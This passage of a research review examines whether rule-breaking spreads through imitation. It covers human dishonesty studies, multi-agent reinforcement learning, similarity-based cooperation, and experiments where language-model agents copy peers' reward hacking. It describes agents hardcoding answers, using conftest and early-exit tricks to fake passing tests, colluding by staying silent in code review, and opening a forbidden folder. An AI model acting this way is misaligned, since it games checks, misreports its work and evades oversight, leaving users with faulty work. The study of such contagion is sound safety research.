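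Other evidence on similarity and cheating is weaker still. In a doctoral thesis, Argaez Corona (2025) asked people to report die rolls that only they could see, and varied how close participants were to their counterparts in social class or politics. Closeness changed what participants expected others to do but did not reliably increase false reports.

The evidence is firmer for the more basic claim that people copy dishonest peers at all. Isler and Gächter (2021), in *Conforming with Peers in Honesty and Cooperation*, asked people to think of a digit from 0 to 9, showed them a random digit, and paid them 50 cents whenever they claimed the two matched. An honest player would claim about two matches in 20 rounds. After 20 rounds, 329 participants learned how many matches one randomly chosen, anonymous peer had claimed, and then played 20 more.

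Each additional claim by the peer raised the observer's own total by about 0.10. People who saw an above-average number of claims made 0.66 more than before, those who saw a below-average number made 0.28 fewer, and those who saw nothing made 0.13 more. Honesty therefore spread as well as dishonesty. But the effect is small. If it stayed the same size from one person to the next, each player would need more than ten observers for the reproduction number to exceed 1.

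### When a visible violation changes the norm

Seeing someone break a rule can make people either more or less likely to break it themselves. In an experiment by Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), summarised by Ayal, people littered more after seeing someone drop litter in a dirty place, and less after seeing it in a clean one. The usual explanation is that littering in a dirty place confirms that people litter there, while littering in a clean place draws attention to a rule that everyone else is keeping. Expectations also mattered in a later experiment on dishonesty by Rauhut (2013), as described by Isler and Gächter. Learning how dishonest a group had been had no clear effect on average, but people who had underestimated the group's dishonesty cheated more afterwards, and people who had overestimated it cheated less.

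Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, tracked such effects over repeated choices and added a cue of similarity. In each of 20 rounds, 842 students had 100 units of money (worth $10) and a charity of their choice had another 100. They could give to the charity, take from it, or leave the money alone. In separate surveys, people regarded taking as inappropriate, but more than 40% of the students took money in the first round.

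From the second round on, some students saw none of their group's choices, some saw the choices, and some also saw who had correctly answered a quiz question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. The researchers estimated how much each student's giving changed for every unit that peers had taken or given in the previous round.

| What students saw | Average change in the charity's balance since round one | Response to each unit peers took | Response to each unit peers gave |
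|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.9 units | n/a | n/a |
| Peers' choices | −21.9 units | −0.24 | None detected |
| Peers' choices and quiz answers | −7.5 units | −0.12 | +0.20 |

Students copied only taking without the cue, but with it they also copied giving, and the decline largely stopped. The balance fell by 5.7 units in groups where all members had given the same kind of answer, whether right or wrong, and by 12.5 units in groups where only half had.

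This result fits poorly with the idea that similarity mainly helps bad behaviour to spread. Students responded to taking, if anything, less strongly when they knew who resembled them, though the two estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference. The result also fits poorly with the goal-inference account, because an answer to a baseball question reveals little about how someone wants to divide money with a charity. Bicchieri and colleagues propose instead that the similarity cue made students identify with their group and avoid stepping out of line with it. They acknowledge that no group saw meaningless quiz results, so the extra information may have mattered in some way unrelated to similarity.

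Someone who sees one rule broken may also break a different one, which *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (2024) calls a norm spillover. In *How Does Unethical Behavior Spread?*, Böhm, Goerg and Wasserka-Zhurakhovska (2023) told participants how dishonest other people had been in one game and then had them play a different one. Learning of more cheating led women, but not men, to cheat more, although both revised their beliefs about other people in the same way. Counting only exact copies of a behaviour would miss this influence.

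### What observational studies add

Outside the laboratory, students who think their peers cheat more also tend to cheat more themselves. *Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2022) combined 38 studies of 24,181 students and found a correlation of 0.37 between the two, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in cheating. Copying may not explain all of this, since students who cheat may assume that others do as well, or may choose friends who cheat. The average is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers excluded 36 of their 79 results as outliers.

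Researchers have long argued over how much of such a correlation reflects influence. A well-known analysis by Christakis and Fowler found that people were more likely to become obese if a friend, sibling or spouse had become obese. Shalizi and Thomas show that influence cannot be established even when the correlation is stronger in one direction. If Ann names Beth as a friend but Beth does not name Ann, and Beth's weight predicts Ann's better than Ann's predicts Beth's, influence seems the natural explanation, because being alike is mutual. But the same pattern could arise without influence if people tend to name friends who are typical of their circle, because a typical member's behaviour better reflects whatever the circle has in common.

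Shalizi and Thomas also show that people can make the opposite mistake and attribute the effects of copying to a personal trait. Suppose two AI models are equally prone to hardcode answers, and developers create a separate team for each model's instances. If one instance happens to start hardcoding and its teammates copy it, its model would look more dishonest in a later comparison. Homophily and imitation would together have created a link between model and behaviour that did not exist at first.

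The size of the error depends on the setting. Aral and colleagues (2009) studied the spread of an app through a social network, and *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* reports their finding that homophily could account for at least half of the adoptions. Crediting every adoption to influence would therefore have overestimated influence at least twofold. The usual remedy is to compare people who have similar recorded traits, but this may not remove all the error. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, used machine learning to infer people's tastes from their earlier choices. Matching people on those tastes reduced the estimate of peer influence significantly more than matching on observable characteristics did.

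A better solution is to find an event that changes people's peers for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) opens with the advisers of Stratton Oakmont, an investment firm expelled from the industry. Many of them moved to other firms, where their new co-workers soon began committing similar frauds. Those firms chose to hire them, so the story alone proves little. The published version of the paper therefore uses mergers between advisory firms, which gave advisers new co-workers they had not chosen. It compares branches of the same merging firm, so firm-wide changes in management cannot explain the result. Advisers became more likely to commit misconduct if the co-workers they met through the merger had a history of it.

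Dimmock and Gerken explain in *Research*, an article on the same findings, that the effect was nearly twice as large when the adviser and the new co-worker shared an ethnicity. It remained significant between co-workers of different ethnicities, according to the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious*. This is the best field evidence covered here that people copy misconduct more from similar peers. The reason is unclear, because Dimmock and Gerken think similar co-workers probably also spend more time together. An adviser who gives everyone's example equal weight would still copy similar colleagues more often if he or she saw more of what they do.

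### From people to AI agents

Isler and Gächter's finding is the most likely to carry over to AI agents because it depends least on social life. Their participants did not know their peers, could not affect their pay and would not deal with them again, yet they still adjusted to what they saw. This influence requires only a record of what a peer did, which agents in a team often have. The case for copying peers with the same goals also applies to any system that has goals and lacks information. Agents may find it easier to identify such peers, since they can sometimes read a peer's instructions instead of inferring its goals from its behaviour. But if the shared goal is a passing score, a peer's cheating is as useful to copy as its honest work.

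Findings about reputation and punishment apply less well to AI agents. In Bicchieri and colleagues' account, people conform because they fear that their group will see deviation as disloyalty and exclude them. An agent whose session ends with its task has little to lose from a teammate's disapproval. Punishing one agent also may not deter the next. An employee who sees a colleague dismissed may remember it for years, but an agent can take account of a peer's punishment only if its context includes it or developers have trained the lesson into its weights.

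It is more doubtful that the effect of group identity carries over to AI agents. Students belong to a university for years, and psychologists explain loyalty to such groups partly by the self-esteem people draw from membership. An agent's team name may be a single line of instructions that the developer changes for the next session. Language models might still favour their own group because they learned from text written by people who do, and they could reproduce this behaviour without drawing self-esteem from membership.

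Studies of people are also a poor guide to how large the effects would be among AI agents. People differ in how easily others sway them. Isler and Gächter found that participants who changed their minds about cooperating after seeing a peer's preferences also shifted further in the honesty game, by 2.3 claims on average compared with 1.6 for the rest. People who resist can stop a behaviour from spreading through a group. Instances of one AI model share the same weights, so if one instance copies an example, most of the others may well copy it in the same situation.

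## Imitation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn or act in the same environment. Most of the agents in the experiments below are small neural networks that steer figures through simulated worlds. They were not trained on human text, so any copying they do must come from their training in these worlds.

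### How reward can teach an agent to copy

A typical training algorithm repeats three steps.

1. The agent's network takes in what the agent currently sees and gives each possible action a probability. The agent picks its actions at random according to these probabilities.
2. The environment pays a reward for certain outcomes, such as reaching a goal.
3. The algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations, and actions followed by low reward become less likely.

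Suppose the learner doesn't know where the goal is but can see another agent that does. At first the learner moves at random and sometimes happens to move the same way as the other agent. It reaches the goal more often when it does, so reinforcement makes it more likely to match the other agent's moves. After many repetitions it follows the other agent, although nobody rewarded it for copying.

Imitation works only if it earns more reward than exploring alone. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) built a game where this is true, called Goal Cycle. It is a small grid with three goal tiles that look alike. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and 1 point for each further tile in a hidden correct order, but loses 1.5 points for a tile out of order. A random guess at the next tile is right half the time, so it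 earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 points on average. Following an agent that knows the order earns 1 point per tile.

Agents trained alone learned to stop after the first tile. When the researchers removed the penalty, a guess became worth +0.5 points, and agents trained alongside experts did not learn to rely on them.

### Why standard agents ignored the experts

Agents using a standard algorithm also stopped after the first tile, even with the penalty in place and two experts in view. Ndousse and colleagues attribute this to how such algorithms learn. For each step in an episode, the algorithm takes the adjustment to the network that would make the chosen action more likely and multiplies it by the reward that followed. It then changes the network by the sum of these results.

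A learner that never gets through a door receives no reward, even if it watches an expert pick up a key and open the door. Every term in the sum used to update its network is then 0, so the network learns nothing from the demonstration. Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, has a similar problem. Until a reward arrives, all its estimates move towards 0, and a network can output 0 everywhere without distinguishing an open door from a closed one.

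The researchers solved this by giving the network a second task, predicting the next image from the current one and the agent's own action. Prediction errors change the network even when there is no reward. Because the experts appear in the images, the network must anticipate their movements to predict well. The task doesn't reward copying, and a learner can still stop following an agent that leads it to low reward.

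With the extra task, some learners matched or beat the experts, while others failed completely. Ndousse and colleagues are inconsistent about which version did best. According to their main text, most runs that predicted the next image beat the experts, but according to a figure caption, it was four of five runs of a variant that only reconstructed the current image. The best learners waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, and followed only once the expert had found the right order.

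Ndousse and colleagues then put the trained agents, without further training, into three new environments with new experts: a four-goal version of the game, a set of four rooms and a maze. Agents that had learned to follow experts did much better than agents trained alone. They also beat agents trained by imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded expert actions. The imitation-learning agents scored below the original three-goal experts in all three environments. A habit of following whoever knows the way still works in a new maze, where a fixed copy of an old expert's behaviour is of little use.

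In one run, the learner could at first solve the game alone, but after about 500,000 training episodes it came to depend on the experts and stopped exploring when they were absent. When the researchers instead switched the same learner to 75% solo episodes at about that point, it kept its ability to play alone and eventually did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

The social learners still outperformed the alternatives when the researchers added to the maze two agents that moved at random. This is a mild test, because random movement gives learners no coherent bad example to follow. In Goal Cycle, learners could also see which agents were doing well, because each agent's colour shifted from red to blue as it collected rewards and went back to red after a penalty. An agent that exploited a flawed reward would also turn blue.

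### Remembering a demonstration

The 2021 agents could follow an expert but could not repeat its route after the expert had left. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) overcame this limit in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, using a three-dimensional version of the game with hills and obstacles. Their agent, MEDAL-ADR, is named after the components of its training, which the researchers removed to see what each contributed.

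| Ingredient | What it does | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeps track of what has happened in the episode | The agent scored nothing |
| Expert | A scripted bot that knows the correct order | The agent avoided the goals and scored nothing |
| Dropout | Makes the bot vanish and reappear during training | The agent followed the bot but could not continue without it |
| Attention loss | Trains the network to predict where the bot is | The agent treated the bot as background noise and scored nothing |
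| Automatic domain randomisation | Makes the training worlds harder as the agent improves | The agent did worse in complex worlds |

To separate following from remembering, the researchers compared the agent's score in three conditions: with the bot present throughout (A_full), present for the first half (A_half) and absent (A_solo). They divided the gains by the bot's own score, E:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

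An agent that ignores the bot has a cultural transmission (CT) score near 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets immediately gets the full benefit in the first condition and half of it in the second, so it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. One that follows perfectly and remembers scores close to 1.

In a simple world, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, then towards 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order for itself. Copying persisted only when the training worlds kept getting harder.

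Bhoopchand and colleagues also showed that the bot's behaviour caused the agent's. Every game had two equally rewarding routes, the correct order and its reverse, and the bot demonstrated one of them at random. In 1,000 trials, whenever the agent completed a circuit in a correct order, it went in the direction the bot had shown. Shared preferences cannot explain this, because the bot's direction was random. MEDAL-ADR's behaviour is also closer to that of language-model agents than the behaviour studied in most work in this field, because it copied what it had just observed while its weights stayed fixed.

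### Following a bad example

MEDAL-ADR also copied bad demonstrations. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the team's earlier preprint on the agent from 2022, describes a bot that showed the correct route for half an episode and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent kept following it. When a bot showed a wrong route from the start and then left, the agent kept repeating that route alone.

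In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) paired the same agent, MEDAL-ADR, with an "anti-expert", a bot that always visited the goals in a wrong order. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in such an episode. MEDAL-ADR followed the anti-expert and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included its recent rewards, which indicated that something was wrong.

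Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues a goal that served it well in training but that its developers did not intend. The bot was almost always right in training, so "follow the bot" and "visit the goals in the correct order" earned the same reward, and the agent did not learn to tell them apart. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, including some whose goals differ from the agent's, so that it learns whom to copy.

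This is the only reinforcement-learning experiment described here in which a learner copied a harmful policy, and the harm was lost points in a game. No learner in these experiments copied reward hacking. Researchers usually give learners a competent expert to copy or let them see which peers are succeeding, because the aim is to make agents learn faster.

The anti-expert is an imperfect stand-in for a peer that cheats on its task. Copying the anti-expert lowers the learner's reward, so further training could teach it to stop, whereas copying a reward hack raises the learner's reward, so the same training would strengthen the habit. An agent that had learned to choose whom to copy based on their success would be better protected against the anti-expert but more exposed to the cheating peer.

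These experiments also provide little evidence about how similarity affects imitation. The expert and the learner always had the same correct order in training, which made copying worthwhile, and the learner never had to choose between a partner that shared its goal and one that did not. Taylor-Davies and colleagues found that people given that choice mostly copied the character whose preferences matched their own. The anti-expert result suggests that MEDAL-ADR had not learned to check whether a partner shared its goal.

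### Learning from a peer's experience

Some training methods let agents learn directly from one another's data instead of having to watch. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent its own network and updated it using every agent's experience. At each step, agent i adjusts its network to reduce

Lᵢ = −log πᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ) × Aᵢ − λ Σₖ wₖ × log πᵢ(aₖ|oₖ) × Aₖ,

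where wₖ = πᵢ(aₖ|oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ|oₖ).

Here πᵢ(a|o) is the probability that agent i takes action a after observing o. The advantage, A, measures how much better an action turned out than agent i's network predicted. The first term is ordinary learning from the agent's own action. The sum adds learning from the actions of every other agent k, weighted by λ (the researchers used 1). Reducing Lᵢ makes agent i more likely to take actions that turned out better than predicted and less likely to take those that turned out worse, whichever agent took them.

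The weight wₖ looks like a preference for similar peers. Suppose a peer takes a shortcut with probability 0.5, while the learner would take it with probability 0.1. The weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the peer's experience counts a fifth as much as the learner's own. If the learner would instead take the shortcut with probability 0.6, the weight is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2.

The weight cancels out the peer's habits. In 100 visits to the same spot, the peer takes the shortcut about 50 times, which count as 50 × 0.2 = 10, the number of times the learner would have taken it in 100 visits of its own. The agents therefore share information about how well an action works, and a peer's habit doesn't influence the learner merely because it is common. If the shortcut exploits a flaw in the reward, the shared information favours the exploit, and all the agents learn from it at once.

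In a simulated warehouse with four robots, agents that shared experience averaged 24.0 deliveries per episode, compared with 13.8 for agents that learned only from their own experience. Most weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so the robots had become similar but not identical.

Parameter sharing goes further and runs all the agents on a single network. In the same warehouse, robots trained this way made only 9.5 deliveries. Christianos and colleagues attribute this to the robots' identical policies, which made it harder for them to coordinate.

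Later work therefore tried to share parameters only among similar agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) sorts agents into groups and gives each group one network, on the assumption that agents should learn together if their observations and rewards work in the same way. The method first learns a short numerical code for each agent. *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that the method learns this code by using it to help predict the agent's next observation and reward, and then clusters agents with similar codes.

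This grouping happens before the main training. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) found that the grouping mostly follows the agents' initial attributes and misses cases where agents of the same type later take on different roles.

In these systems, similarity determines whose experience shapes an agent's behaviour, but the training method makes the selection, not the agent. Similarity also acts through training when traits pass between language models of shared origin. If one agent in a group that shares a network discovers a reward hack, the update changes every member, including those that never interacted with it. Their logs would then show many agents misbehaving in the same way without exchanging messages, which would look like correlated failure even though it started with one agent's experience.

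### Acting on a measure of similarity

Similarity can also change what agents do together without any copying. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied agents that choose at the same time, so neither can imitate the other's choice. Each sees only a noisy number for how different the other agent's policy is from its own.

Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. With one of their settings, an agent's payoffs are as follows.

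| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Each agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect and get 1 each, even though they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

Now suppose each agent cooperates exactly when the difference it sees is no greater than its own threshold. That difference is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, so the difference never exceeds 1 and both agents always cooperate.

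A developer might try to gain an advantage by lowering one agent's threshold to 0.8, which makes the gap 0.2. This agent cooperates only if 0.2 plus the random number is at most 0.8, so it cooperates 60% of the time and defects 40% of the time. But the other agent also sees the gap and now cooperates only 80% of the time. In this game, an agent gets 3 points when the other agent cooperates and 1 point when it defects itself, so the agent with the lowered threshold averages 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.8 points. It would have received 3 points if the developer had left the threshold alone. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because it also opens a gap. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

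Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and ordinary training tends to lead to it. In a more complex version of the game, neural networks that started from random settings and learned against each other ended up defecting in essentially all of 26 runs. A willingness to cooperate with similar agents benefits an agent only if the other agent already has the same policy. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 pairs was about −2.77, on a scale where full cooperation gives −1 and full defection gives −5.

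"Cooperation" in these games means only that the players benefit each other, and the same payoffs can describe collusion. Suppose two agents review each other's code, and both have hardcoded an answer to pass a broken test. An agent gets 3 points if its work is approved and 1 point for reporting the other's violation. If both stay silent, each gets 3. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both report, each gets 1. These payoffs match the table above, with silence as cooperation. The threshold policies that sustained cooperation would therefore sustain silence, and the user would receive two faulty programs.

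The general theory allows such outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some measure of difference can support any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. This condition concerns only the players, so an outcome can meet it even if it harms others.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) later had nine language models play the game, and gave each a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but never at 100%.

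The models' written reasoning suggests that many cooperated out of self-interest. They often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. If that probability is b, the payoffs above give an average of 3b for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when b exceeds one third. Decision theorists disagree about this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

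A score can justify that inference only if it predicts how the other player will act. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the score came from, which in some cases was random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when a random score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised such a score as noise, but still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when it reached 100%. A false claim of similarity could therefore be enough to make some models cooperate.

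Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. Their games had no third party to harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would cooperate as readily if it harmed a user. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players, so collusion based on a similarity score is more plausible between two agents than across a large team.

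## Controlled experiments on copying a peer's violation

Several groups have tested whether language-model agents copy a peer's rule-breaking, mostly by showing some agents a violation and counting how many then commit one. Vaid ran the largest set, 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and preregistered the design, main outcome and analysis of each. Most models copied cheats readily, and a few hardly ever did. The rates also depended heavily on the kind of violation the agents saw and what they knew about how their work would be judged.

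### How the first cheats arise

Vaid used programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a public collection in which each problem has a wrong test, as in the leap-year job. Every agent's instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Agents could run the tests before submitting, so they could find out that honest code would fail.

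The first 14 experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, but the record was still empty, so they could not have been copying anyone.

Only the team agents were told that a submission counts as accepted when it passes the visible tests, and this one sentence explained the gap. Lone agents given the sentence often cheated, and team agents without it rarely did. Team size mattered little. In a later experiment with empty records, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did.

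The sentence described how the grading worked, which many operators would consider harmless information to give an agent. It did not permit cheating, which the instructions still prohibited.

### The effect of seeing an accepted cheat

Agents could read their teammates' code from the second round on. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

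This gap probably overstates the effect of exposure, because the cheats came from the teams' own agents and were not randomly assigned. If each agent in a team of 16 had the same 33% chance of cheating in the first round, only about one team in 600 would have had an all-honest record. The honest records therefore probably came mostly from problems on which few agents were inclined to cheat, and few would have been inclined to cheat on them in later rounds either.

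Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the record. One varied the number of accepted cheats from zero to three, with 78 agents per condition for each of three models.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat accounted for most of the rise. With gpt-5.6-terra, one cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 17% to 58%, so it swayed about half (49%) of those that would otherwise have stayed honest. Three cheats raised the share to 68%. If each had independently had the same effect as the first, the share would have been 89%, so the later cheats apparently added little. This looks like what Centola and Macy call simple contagion, in which one source is enough.

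Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these rates describe what happens once an accepted cheat exists, not how often one would arise in the teams that companies run.

### Cheating again on a new problem

An agent that has copied one cheat might go on to cheat elsewhere. Vaid gave agents two problems in the same conversation. The first came with either an accepted cheat or an empty record in view, and the second came with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of the others. The second problem had a different faulty test, so the agents could not reuse the old code and instead carried over the general approach.

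In another experiment, a fresh agent took over for the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance with 168 agents in each condition. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on the full conversation history. That history contained the teammate's cheat and often the agent's own, so agents on the second problem may have been repeating themselves as much as copying a peer. If agents hand work to one another through short notes, the habit may not carry over, although notes that recommended the cheat could presumably pass it on.

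### Networks of 256 agents

All these experiments measure a single step, from a visible cheat to the agent that reads it. To test whether cheating spreads further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw the code its six neighbours submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and no submission was labelled as accepted or rejected.

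When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, growing by about 40% per round. This rate is not a reproduction number, because an agent that cheated in one round could cheat again in the next.

The planted cheater cannot have caused all of the cheating in that first round. Only six of the 191 unscripted agents, or about 3%, were its neighbours, so at least 8% of the agents with no cheating neighbour must have cheated. Vaid found a likely cause in a separate experiment. When agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Seeing honest work fail can evidently push an agent towards cheating, but this is not imitation, because the peers had followed the rule.

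Over all rounds, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. This is evidence that cheating spreads between neighbours, but after the first round the agents' own behaviour determined who had a cheating neighbour. The networks also worked on two different problems. Cheating spread on one, while all 3,055 agents working on the other followed the rule. If the 2% includes agents from the second problem, it is too low a baseline for the first.

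The second problem used the same model and the same kind of network, and it also had a planted cheater, but the cheating did not spread. Whether a cheat spreads may therefore depend as much on the task as on the agents' readiness to copy. Two problems are too few to show which kinds of task are vulnerable.

Vaid also varied the shape of the networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. The higher rate in random networks is consistent with simple contagion, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

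### Which models copy

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more often when it could see that a peer's cheat had been accepted, as did two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, as it never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Ozer and colleagues found the same with a scripted peer that confessed to hardcoding its answer. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in any condition, although more than 90% of the agents running on them read the peer's message when there was one. Most of these agents that worked alongside the confessing peer reported it to the user, which agents running on other models rarely did.

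The other models in that experiment differed mainly in when their agents decided whether to cheat. DeepSeek V4 Pro's agents usually tried an honest solution first, and their cheating rate rose from 78% with a silent peer to 98% after the confession. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents cheated every time, whatever the peer did. In 86% of their sessions, the code passed the faulty test on the first run, before the peer had posted anything, and none of the agents read the message, so the peer had little chance to influence them.

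Cheating was also far more common overall than among Vaid's lone agents, and the instructions may explain why. Ozer and colleagues told agents that three earlier attempts had failed and that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. The statement about acceptance is almost the same as the sentence that raised cheating in Vaid's teams. The instructions also forbade editing the test file but did not mention hardcoding.

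Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, reported what looks like the opposite ranking, with a Claude model copying far more than an OpenAI model. They used reinforcement learning to produce two small models that habitually cheated. One reported failed tests as passes by adding a "conftest" file, a settings file that the testing program loads automatically. The other made the program exit with a success code before any failure could register. The researchers then gave 14 other models several of the cheating models' passing submissions, all from other tasks, as references. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check that the tricks could not fool.

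| Model shown the references | Conftest trick, 3 references | Conftest trick, 10 references | Exit trick, 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

These results are compatible with the perfect record of Claude Opus 5.5, for several reasons. The most obvious is that none of the models in the table took part in Vaid's experiments. Copying of the conftest trick fell from 85% to 17% between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, so a developer's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will behave.

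The violations also look different to an agent that reads them. Hu and colleagues note that a conftest file resembles an ordinary test file that a programmer might reuse, whereas a bare command to exit has no apparent connection with the problem. Some agents may have included the conftest file without recognising it as a cheat. An agent is much less likely to make that mistake with a line of code that returns a particular wrong answer for a particular test input, especially when the instructions forbid this.

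GPT-5.5's near-zero rates cover only its first attempts. When a first attempt failed, Hu and colleagues showed the agent the test errors and let it try again. GPT-5.5 then cheated in 15% of these cases after seeing three conftest references, and in 25% after seeing ten. Vaid's agents could run the tests before submitting, so their situation was closer to a retry than to a first attempt. A ranking of models based on first attempts could easily change once the agents have seen honest code fail.

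Hu and colleagues note that an agent may also copy little because it can't understand or reproduce the trick, and most of the weaker open models in their experiment copied almost nothing. Inability is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's low copying, since it identified the faulty test and reported it every time.

### When a cheat outlives its source

Hu and colleagues also tested a chain of agents in which only the first saw code from the model that had learned to cheat. Each later agent received passing submissions from the agent before it.

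Their mathematical analysis gives the condition for a rare cheat to become more common. Let x be the share of cheats among the submissions that agents pass on. An agent that reads k of them has a probability of about kx of finding one cheat, as long as x is small. If it then cheats with probability θ₁, each attempt yields about kθ₁x new cheats. With no cheats among its references, an agent passes the tests with probability u₀, so there are about u₀ passing submissions per attempt. The share of cheats is therefore multiplied at each step by

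R = kθ₁/u₀.

Suppose agents read five references and copy a lone cheat 10% of the time. On tasks they can solve honestly 80% of the time, R is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 and the cheat fades, but on tasks they can solve honestly only 25% of the time, R is 0.5/0.25 = 2 and the cheat spreads. It spreads in the second case because less honest work passes and can be handed on, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat.

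Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On tasks that a model solved no more than half the time, however, cheating persisted in several chains after the source had gone, and the exit trick became more common among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents as it spread. This is partly because the set-up selected for success, as Chassang's farms did, by sending only passing work down the chain. A team that also circulated failed attempts might dilute cheats more.

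Along the chain, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents increasingly surrounded the exit trick with comments justifying it, and the comments became more persuasive. Hu and colleagues showed code from the sixth step of a chain to new agents whose first attempt had failed. With three references, Qwen3-235B cheated in 65% of cases, compared with 8.5% when the references came from the original source. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 30% and 4.5%. A cheat can evidently become easier to copy as agents rework it, though the later code may have differed in other ways too.

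### Rules outside programming

Every task described so far was a programming job with tests that an agent could game. Two other experiments used simpler violations.

*Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026), a trade publication article by an AI research engineer at the cybersecurity vendor Check Point, describes a controlled experiment. The agent had a finance task that needed a file from a folder it was not allowed to open. It could obey by reporting that it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten teammates, all of which Check Point had scripted.

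The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs in which its teammates did not argue for doing so. It opened the folder less often when they did: in 11% of runs when they insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they compared the costs and benefits, and 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour.

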